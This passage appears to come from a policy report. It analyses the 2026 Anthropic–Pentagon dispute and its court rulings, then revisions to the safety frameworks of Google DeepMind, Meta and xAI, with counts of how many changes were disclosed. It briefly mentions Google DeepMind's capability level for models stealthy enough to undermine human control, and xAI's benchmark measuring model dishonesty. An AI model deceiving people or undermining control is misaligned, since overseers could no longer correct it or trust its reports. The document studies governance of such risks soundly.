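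The Pentagon's suppliers accepted a usage policy less restrictive than the one for ordinary customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the policy permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says it also permitted weapons development. Anthropic always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

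Amodei defends the two limits on different grounds. He thinks AI models are not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, but he accepts that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence one day. He supports partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. Because the limit on fully autonomous weapons rests on a judgement about present technology, Anthropic could drop it without breaking any principle once the technology improves.

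The US government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could assemble millions of them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei argues that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI, and Anthropic's surveillance limit is based on this claim. The limit covers only Americans, since Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence work.

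In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses" on a new platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the same week Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. According to the undisputed account in the order from the District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed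 out that Hegseth was treating Claude as a danger to national security in one threat and as essential in the other.

Amodei refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree, though O'Brien (2026) reported that the company was not walking away from negotiations. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. A day later his under secretary, Emil Michael, wrote, "I think we are very close here," and was still sending Amodei draft contract language.

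In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, published on 5 March, Amodei (2026) offered to provide Claude at nominal cost while the Pentagon moved to another supplier. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked message to staff, in which he had called the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal "safety theater".

### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts disagreed both on whether to suspend the government's actions and in their final rulings. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the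 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on defence procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Do Anthropic's restrictions count? | No, because it enforced them in good faith | Yes, because it trained Claude to refuse tasks |
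| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |

The split is largely due to the different wording of the two laws, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Under the law in the D.C. Circuit case, a risk exists if any person may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives do not matter. RedState reports that he had no reason to doubt they were "noble".

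Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress passed the law out of concern about sabotage by foreign adversaries, not about an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk being designated a supply chain risk (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The law professor Kevin Frazier similarly faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat (Frazier, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*).

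The judges also saw the technical risk differently. Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", because Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training. Lin found that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. Both can be right, because Anthropic has no control over the model already in use but trains the next one. The District Court for the Northern District of California noted, however, that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it, and that the government had not explained in its record why such tests would miss a problem.

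The courts disagreed about free speech even though both were looking at the same few weeks, so differences between the laws cannot explain the disagreement. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years, including in a long essay by Amodei in January, and that the Pentagon had acted only when the company refused the Pentagon's term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of his opinion. Lin answered that Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years and that nobody had called them a security risk until the dispute became public.

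Timing doesn't show whether the response was to Anthropic's refusal of the term or to its criticism of the Pentagon, because both came in the same statement. The breadth of the response is better evidence. Ending a contract would have solved a contractual problem. Forbidding defence contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, would have done nothing more for the safety of the Pentagon's systems, which supports Lin's view of the measures she reviewed. The D.C. Circuit was considering a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which a dispute over terms explains more easily.

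If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, other developers that want government business will have a legal reason to state limits of this kind only in contracts, which rely on the customer to obey them. Training the model to refuse enforces a limit more reliably, but Katsas treated that conduct as manipulation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, in *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who supported the request (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek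 (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from the work contractors do for it, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other government and commercial business. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government was expected to appeal.

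### Why the outcomes differed

OpenAI and Google could change their promises on their own by editing a web page. Anthropic's limits were terms of a contract with the Pentagon, which wanted them removed, so Anthropic could not drop them without the Pentagon knowing that it had given in. But the contract did little to make the limits effective. The District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so the company might never have learned of a breach.

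Staff pressure was strongest at Google in 2018, when the company risked losing AI researchers over one contract, and it has achieved less since. In March 2026, OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but their employers kept working with the Pentagon.

The leaders' general views explain less than one might expect. Amodei believes as firmly as Hassabis and Manyika that democracies should lead in AI and use it to defend themselves. Unlike them, he thinks a democratic government might use AI against its own citizens. He had said so publicly for long enough that giving way would have been embarrassing. Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created it.

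Anthropic feared that refusing would lose it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" overall in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. Lin's injunction then limited the damage. Anthropic could absorb the losses, and it still listed its shares in November. The Pentagon did take its business elsewhere. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Claude by October.

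As in the Alder example, keeping a promise hurts a company more and achieves less when a rival takes the business. It is hard to say how much less in this case, because OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. If those terms are as strict as Anthropic's, the Pentagon had no need to insist that Anthropic drop its limits. If they forbid only what is already illegal, Amodei was right to complain about safety theatre.

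### Who should decide

The administration argued that the choice belongs to people voters can remove. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*). Nobody elected Amodei, and if his judgement can limit what the military does, so can that of the next chief executive, who might refuse uses that most citizens support. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes the case more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks the military cannot base its plans on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a system on which missions depend.

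Anthropic's conduct gave this worry some basis. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting the company's leaders offered to consider exceptions to the limits if the Pentagon called them in real time. This would have given the company more influence over a military operation than a flat ban does, though the leaders may have meant it as flexibility. An Anthropic executive also asked a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

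The reply is that refusing to sell something is different from commanding an army. Lin wrote in March that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch, and Hegseth had told him that there were many other suppliers. This is a good answer as long as the Pentagon has other suppliers. If every leading developer refused the same use, they would in effect be setting military policy, and the democratic objection would be much stronger.

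The democratic argument also depends on voters or their representatives having chosen the term "all lawful uses", but Hegseth imposed it by memorandum. Congress has not voted to let the government use AI to build profiles of Americans from data it buys, though the practice may be lawful because no statute forbids it. Without such a vote, a company that declines to help is not overruling a democratic decision.

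Anthropic's case on autonomous weapons depends more on what it knows as the manufacturer. It knows a good deal about how Claude fails, and a supplier that thinks its product is unsafe for some purpose should say so. But the Pentagon also tests the models, and it knows more about combat. After hearing the warning, an elected government could reasonably decide to accept the risk and use another company's model.

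Congress could settle both questions by legislating. OpenAI says it supports laws on the highest-risk military uses of AI. Amodei's argument about surveillance would be much weaker if Congress debated and authorised the practice.

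## Safety framework revisions at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The public learned what Anthropic had promised about military use because the Pentagon objected to it. Few people outside a company have as strong a reason to compare versions of its safety framework, so most readers rely on the company's account of what changed. Google DeepMind announced its revisions and, in 2026, added a list of changes. Meta replaced its framework in 2025 without announcing it, then published a changelog with the next version. xAI has revised its framework four times, and Zhu found no description from the company of what changed.

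### Google DeepMind's research threshold

Google DeepMind builds its Frontier Safety Framework around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. The company lists four versions, published between May 2024 and April 2026. Version 2.0 came out on 4 February 2025, the same day Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance.

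| Subject | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that speeds up AI research | Progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | As in 3.0 |
| Who reviews safety decisions | Bodies "such as" three named councils | "The appropriate governance function" | As in 3.0, plus a short section that names no body |
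| Stopping work | A plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" | No such clause | No such clause |
| Reason to lower security | Similar models "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks" | Similar models "have weaker security applied" | As in 3.0 |
| Safety cases after release | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" | "May be updated as a result of" monitoring |
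| The framework itself | Revisions "as appropriate" | "Updated at least once a year" | "Reviewed at least once a year" |

One of the critical levels is for models that speed up AI research. Google DeepMind (2025) said, for example, that doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024 would count. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) includes neither the figure nor the dates.

The figure was only an example, but it gave outsiders something to measure against. Google DeepMind does not specify how much acceleration counts as "substantial" under the threshold in version 3.0, or which "historical rates" it means. Such measurements are possible, since METR has estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before. But if METR produced the same estimate for Google, nobody could tell whether it met the threshold.

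Google DeepMind also changed "can or has been used" to "has been used". Under version 2.0, a model met the definition as soon as it could speed up research that much. Now a model meets it only after it has done so, and by then the company may have used the model for months without the security it recommends for such models. The company sets alert thresholds to warn it when a model is getting close, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

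Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced that Google DeepMind had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. This is partly fair for cyberattacks. Version 2.0 had two cyber levels, one of which covered models that made it much cheaper to attack organisations with weak security. Version 3.0 drops that lesser threat and has a single level, for models whose help with high-impact attacks adds to the expected harm "at severe scale". This does sharpen the focus, but Google DeepMind also dropped its test of a tenfold reduction in the cost of serious attacks and does not put a number on "severe scale".

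No part of the research threshold became more precise. The most plausible innocent explanation is better calibration. Google DeepMind argues in version 3.0 that nobody is likely to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it can judge a model partly by how fast its own research is going. The wording "has been used" suits that method. The pace of AI progress is also hard to define, as Anthropic found when it rewrote its own threshold twice, but Anthropic responded by adding detail, including a worked figure. A company that plans to measure its own acceleration has more use for a number than one that relies on tests, so better calibration could explain a different number but hardly explains the lack of one.

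### Unnamed reviewers

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that might approve the company's plan for a model close to a critical capability level. Stelling and colleagues marked the company down for replacing the names with "appropriate governance function". The old text had not required approval from any of the three, because it introduced them with "such as" and joined them with "and/or", so removing the names weakened the framework less than it might seem. It did, however, require the AGI Safety Council to review periodically how the company was applying the framework. Version 3.0 does not assign this review to any named body.

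Google DeepMind kept the councils after it edited the framework. In March 2026, its *Responsibility & Safety* page still described an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg and a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews projects. Google (2026) describes two other bodies: a Launch Review forum that approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council made up of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. I think Google probably chose a general phrase so that it would not have to rewrite the framework whenever it reorganises. Because the phrase is general, outsiders cannot tell which group would decide that a dangerous model is safe enough, or whether that group is independent of the people who want to launch it.

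Legal drafting may also explain some of the vaguer wording. Once regulators can hold a company to its framework, its lawyers have reason to prefer sentences that are hard to breach, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary." This motive is innocent, but that doesn't make the change harmless, because vaguer wording binds the company less.

### Other companies' models

Google DeepMind gave competitors' conduct more weight in version 3.0 of its safety framework. When it decides whether to release a model with a dangerous capability, it may now consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low".

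That reasoning is sound for a single release, because people who want dangerous help will go to the less protected model. As with OpenAI's clause on careless competitors, the argument gets weaker as more companies rely on it.

Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind does not have to announce that it is relying on a rival's conduct. It also does not promise, as OpenAI does, that its own safeguards will always be stronger than the rival's, although they are in its main example.

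Stelling and colleagues write that version 2.0 had no provision of this kind. This is true of decisions to release a model, but version 2.0 had a narrower provision on security. It let Google DeepMind lower its recommended security if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Version 3.0 requires only that the other models have weaker security, so Google DeepMind can lower its recommendation because other companies have been careless, even without evidence that such models are harmless.

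Google DeepMind also dropped the version 2.0 sentence about putting deployment or development on hold. Because it used "may", the sentence never committed the company to a pause, but it was that version's clearest acknowledgement that the company might have to stop. Under version 3.0, further development of a model past a critical level requires adequate security for its weights, while the rules on safeguards apply only to deployment.

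Those deployment rules became stricter in some ways. Version 2.0 required a safety case before a model became generally available, and version 3.0 requires one before any external deployment. For models that speed up research, it also requires one before large-scale use inside Google. Google DeepMind also added a critical level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. By Zhu's count, Google DeepMind weakened or removed 17 commitments in version 3.0, strengthened seven and added eight.

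### What version 3.1 strengthened

The balance was better in April 2026, when Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, by Zhu's count.

The most useful addition is a set of Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is "significant but not severe" and so apply earlier than the critical levels. One level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that the company cannot rule out that they would undermine human control. Version 3.0 included a similar level, but only as an illustration, and attached no rule to it. The company must now periodically assess the risk from such models, including their use inside Google, and add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable.

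Google DeepMind also raised its recommended security for models at the three misuse levels. The new standard, Security Level 2+, adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups, with measures such as background checks and teams that look for insider threats. Anthropic, by contrast, had narrowed its ASL-3 standard in May 2025 by excluding more insiders from the threats it covers.

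Version 3.0 listed the conditions under which a dangerous model's risk would be acceptable, and introduced the list with "if, for example". Version 3.1 removed "for example", so the conditions are no longer just examples, though they still leave much to the company's judgement.

The changelog's six entries describe the main additions well, but they do not mention that the company now promises to review the framework every year instead of updating it. That change is defensible, since a good framework does not need an annual rewrite. A more worrying omission concerns models that set off an alert but are still far from the critical level. In version 3.0 the company might respond to such a model by adding tests, while in version 3.1 it may respond by moving the alert threshold. A threshold that triggers too early does need adjusting, but a company in a hurry would also find this option convenient.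 The changelog entry closest to this change is "more detail on our risk management process".

An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges the revision an improvement but finds external accountability limited and the new governance section thin. That section is a single paragraph in which Google DeepMind calls its governance "well-established and comprehensive". The revision does not restore the "2x".

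### Meta's replaced file

Meta published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025. By 28 March it had replaced it with a different document under the same version number.

Zhu found that most of the edits were trivial, such as changes to American spelling, but two were material. The first narrowed the range of models the framework covered. Meta (2025) had applied it to future models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Meta deleted "match or", so the framework no longer covered a model that only equalled the best in the world.

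The second edit changed the rule against releasing high-risk models. Meta had promised not to release a model that gave significant help towards "a catastrophic outcome", and it replaced that phrase with "a threat scenario". In Meta's terms, a threat scenario is one essential part of the route to a catastrophe, such as a fully automated attack that breaks into a well-defended company and holds it to ransom. The new wording probably made the rule stricter, because a model can help with one part without making the whole catastrophe possible. It also matched the document's definition of high risk, which suggests that Meta was correcting a drafting error.

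The narrower scope also has an innocent explanation. Meta's framework covered only "net new" dangers, which people could not already bring about with existing tools, and a model that merely matches existing ones is less likely to create any. But this reasoning suits Meta less well than it would suit other companies, because Meta was releasing its models' weights, which lets users remove the safeguards. An open model that equals the best closed one may therefore be more dangerous, even though it is no more capable.

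Meta probably saw the replacement as a cleanup rather than a new version, since many of the edits were trivial. But it also changed which models its promises covered, and it could easily have given the document a new version number.

### From "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations"

Meta was much more open about its next revision. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a "significantly updated and more rigorous" framework on 8 April.

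| Subject | Version 1.1, February 2025 | Version 2, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A high-risk model | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| The contribution that matters | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | The model would "substantially contribute" to one |
| A critical risk that Meta cannot reduce, in the scope statement | "Stop development" and take the listed measures | Take the listed measures |
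| Who approves a release | "A leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Releasing weights | "We intend to continue to openly release models" | A benefit, if consistent with the framework's processes |

The changelog records the most important weakening: "High threshold measure changed from 'Do not release' to 'Deploy with mitigations.'" A reader could tell from this entry alone which rule had changed and in which direction.

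The change is probably smaller than the two labels suggest. Under version 1.1, Meta was already supposed to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, and it could release moderate-risk models. It had not explained whether it could release a high-risk model after making it safer. Version 2 allows this, but only if Meta has "strong additional evidence" that attackers cannot defeat the safeguards and that the remaining risk is moderate or lower. OpenAI has a similar rule for its High models. If the old rule was meant to keep dangerous capabilities from the public, a well-protected model can still do that, and the revision is an adaptation. Its weakness is that compliance is harder to check, because outsiders can see whether Meta has released a model but have to rely largely on Meta to know how well the safeguards work.

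Version 2 of Meta's framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is stricter in other places. The old test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which made an allowance for competitors because a model did not meet the test if a rival's model could do the same thing. The new wording, "substantially contribute", removes most of that allowance. This part of Meta's framework therefore depends less on rivals than before, whereas Google DeepMind's revisions made its framework depend on them more.

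Meta also added loss of control as a category of catastrophic risk and promised to publish a preparedness report for each frontier model release, closed or open. The reports must cover test results, safeguards and the reasons for the release decision, and Meta must explain any redactions as far as it safely can. The new framework names the two officers who can approve a release, whereas version 1.1 referred only to an unnamed leadership team. However, one officer supervises the other and either can approve a release, so naming them makes it clearer who is responsible but doesn't add an independent check.

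Meta may have removed "stop development" from the scope statement simply to tidy the text. The introduction to version 2 still makes both development and deployment of a dangerous model depend on safeguards that Meta has put in place and validated. But a promise to stop should be prominent, as it was in the earlier version. Zhu counts 13 commitments strengthened, 11 weakened and 57 added across the whole revision.

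### Meta and open weights

In version 1.1, Meta called sharing weights a key benefit of its open approach because it let outsiders see how a model worked and test it independently. Meta intended to "continue to openly release models to the ecosystem", in line with the framework's processes.

Version 2 drops that sentence from the corresponding passage. Meta still praises openness, but it now puts research papers and preparedness reports first and model weights last, and says that releasing weights must be consistent with the framework. It describes what outsiders can do "when open sourcing models", without saying how often that will be. Meta also distinguishes closed releases from open ones, and it must update a preparedness report if it moves a model from closed to open release.

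Meta's two revisions are consistent with each other. "Do not release" is a sensible rule for a company that gives its weights away, but "deploy with mitigations" makes more sense for a model that stays on the company's own servers, where the company can watch for misuse and repair its filters. Meta could not easily have kept its old enthusiasm for open weights while also promising safeguards that withstand determined attackers.

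Someone worried about biological weapons would see Meta as more careful now that it hesitates before an irreversible release. But researchers and small companies that built on Meta's models have lost a statement of intent they may have relied on, and a preparedness report does not replace a model they can run and examine themselves. Meta had only written "we intend", which is weaker than a promise, and it never ruled out keeping a model closed.

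### xAI's unexplained revisions

xAI published two drafts of its framework in February 2025, a full version that August, and revisions in December 2025 and June 2026. Zhu found no changelog, announcement or marked-up text for any of them. By June 2026, California required large developers to publish a justification with any material change.

| Subject | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by outsiders | February 2025: external red teams will test the safeguards | August 2025: no commitment to external testing |
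| Information for outsiders | February 2025: what xAI "would" share | August 2025: what it "may also provide" |
| Reports to law enforcement | February 2025: xAI will notify them "immediately" | August 2025: "we may notify" |
| Honesty test | December 2025: dishonest in "less than 1 out of 2" cases on MASK | June 2026: a general criterion with "a margin of security" |

In its February draft, xAI committed to having its safeguards tested by external red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to Stelling and colleagues, by August it said only that it "may" give external red teams or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. Zhu treats that offer as a separate commitment about disclosure and finds that xAI kept a commitment to test its safeguards but no longer said that outsiders would do it. On either reading, xAI dropped its commitment to independent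 testing.

The best defence of this change is that the February text was a draft and so open to change. xAI may have found that it could not line up qualified testers for every model, but it could have said so, or limited the promise to its most capable models. Two days after publishing the August version, xAI replaced the file to delete "AISI", the usual abbreviation for a government AI safety institute, from a list of organisations that had helped it choose topics for its biological weapons filter. Zhu did not count this deletion as material. It was probably a correction, but readers could not tell whether the institute had been involved.

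xAI's honesty threshold is a clearer case. The company would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to lie and checks whether it contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. This standard was very lenient, and one benchmark is a narrow basis for judging whether people can keep control of a model. There were good reasons to replace the threshold, and in December xAI still planned to add thresholds from other benchmarks.

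In June xAI instead adopted a criterion for judging whether each "systemic risk", and the overall risk, is acceptable. The new rule is broader because it applies to every risk that xAI identifies, but it has no number, so outsiders can no longer check for themselves whether xAI has failed it. The most likely explanation for the change is legal drafting, since "systemic risk" is the EU AI Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. But xAI could have used the EU's term and still kept a number, preferably a stricter one.

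xAI's silence also hides its improvements. Across the four revisions, Zhu counts 43 commitments that it weakened, removed or moved elsewhere, but also 23 that it strengthened and 22 that it added. The small December 2025 revision was mostly an improvement. A company that weakened its framework for good reasons, or strengthened it, would gain from saying so, and a short list of changes costs almost nothing to write.

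xAI was just as quiet about its legal form. Elon Musk founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that, according to state records, xAI had ended that status by May 2024, and that it had not announced the change. In the same year, Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose.

xAI gave up a duty to consider the public when it dropped its benefit corporation status. A company that does this owes the public an explanation, even if the public could never have enforced the duty. The public lost few rights in the change, and having fewer duties may make a company simpler to run and finance.

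## How much of the change companies disclose

A company that publishes a list of its changes can still omit most of them. Zhu compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks with what the companies wrote about each revision. The companies clearly identified only about a third of the material changes.

### How Zhu counted changes

Zhu set out to collect every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with each changelog, announcement or marked-up text that accompanied a revision. Five developers had published only one version. The other seven (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver) had published 26 versions between them, 19 of them revisions.

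Zhu traced twelve of these revisions clause by clause. Zhu treated five others as fully disclosed because Anthropic had published a redline of each, a copy of the text with every edit marked. The remaining two were early revisions by Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

To trace a revision, Zhu looked in the new version for the passage on the same subject as each old commitment, then searched for commitments that the old version lacked. This produced 710 entries, each recording whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added a commitment, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Zhu counted mixed changes as weakenings.

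A change was material if it altered at least one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment, such as which models or dangers it covers;
- the threshold or event that triggers it;
- the people or organisations who must act;
- its strength, as when "will" becomes "may";
- what the company will disclose, and to whom;
- the consequence, meaning what the company must do once a test gives a certain result.

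Renumbering, rewording that left a promise equally strong, and dropping an example did not count. Dropping an item from a list that began with "including" did count, because such a list sets the scope of a promise.

Zhu then asked what a reader would learn about each material change from the company's account alone. Microsoft, for instance, used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve, and in 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months. Its changelog reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader learns that the timing changed but not that the discussions may now be half as frequent, so Zhu coded the change as partially announced. Zhu would have coded it as announced if Microsoft had written that the discussions would be less frequent, and as silent if Microsoft had not mentioned the timing.

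### The strict and lenient rates

The silent revision rate has two forms, because people can disagree about whether a vague mention counts as disclosure:

strict rate = (partially announced + silent) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes when it replaced its trial framework in 2025. It announced 18, partially announced 14 and did not announce the other 10. Its strict rate of non-disclosure, which includes the partially announced changes, is 24 of 42, or 57%. Its lenient rate, which excludes them, is 10 of 42, or 24%.

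Anthropic made 86 material changes in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It announced 28, including the end of its pause commitment, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate of undisclosed changes, which includes those partially announced, is 67%. The lenient rate, which counts only the unannounced changes, is 31%. One of the unannounced changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Another moved Anthropic's commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document.

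The 95% intervals for the two companies' strict rates overlap, running from 42% to 71% for OpenAI and from 57% to 76% for Anthropic, so these figures do not show that OpenAI was more open than Anthropic.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partial | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
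| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI trial version to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
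| xAI, four revisions | 88 | – | – | – | No account | No account | 65% |

*Share of material changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them. Additions are left out.

Across the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, 30% of material changes were silent on the lenient measure (95% interval 26% to 35%), which counts only changes that companies did not announce at all. The strict measure also counts changes that companies partially announced, usually by naming a group of commitments without saying what had happened to them. These made up another 34%, bringing the silent share to 64% (59% to 69%).

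xAI has no rate because it published no account, but one could fairly count all 88 of its changes as silent. That would raise the overall strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

### Lists, essays and redlines

The length of a company's explanation was a weak guide to how many of its changes it disclosed. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to about 14,000 words but left two-thirds of the changes undisclosed on the strict measure. Google DeepMind described version 3.1 in 358 words, divided into six items, and had the lowest rate of undisclosed changes in the study. Across the eight revisions, this rate fell as the number of separate items rose (a rank correlation of −0.58), and it was more weakly correlated with the number of words (−0.24). Eight revisions are too few to measure either relationship well. The rate was 61% for companies that published lists and 70% for those that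 wrote prose, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Zhu tested the redlines by examining one, for Anthropic's small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. It marked all five material changes, while the two written summaries that Anthropic published with it left out the substance of two of them. But redlines give trivial and important edits the same prominence. For two of the five changes, Anthropic did not explain anywhere whether the commitment had become stricter or looser.

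Companies were least likely to disclose changes to governance, such as who approves or reviews a decision. On the strict measure, they made 78% of these changes silently, compared with 53% of changes to what a company must do after a test result. Zhu did not test whether such differences between topics could be due to chance.

Companies show no sign of having become more open since January 2026, when California began requiring large developers to justify material changes. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it, but these are too few revisions to show that the law had no effect.

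### Weakenings and strengthenings

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions. In 230 of them, or 75% (70% to 80%), the company weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it out of the framework. The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out.

The 75% figure omits the 173 commitments that companies added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48% of all material changes. That percentage is too generous to the companies because some new commitments require little of them, but the 75% figure alone gives the impression that the frameworks shrank, when several grew.

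A change that Zhu coded as a weakening may also be an adaptation, because the study records whether the wording became weaker or stronger, not whether the new wording serves the commitment's purpose. For example, Zhu coded Anthropic's 2024 decision to allow interim measures instead of a pause as a silent weakening.

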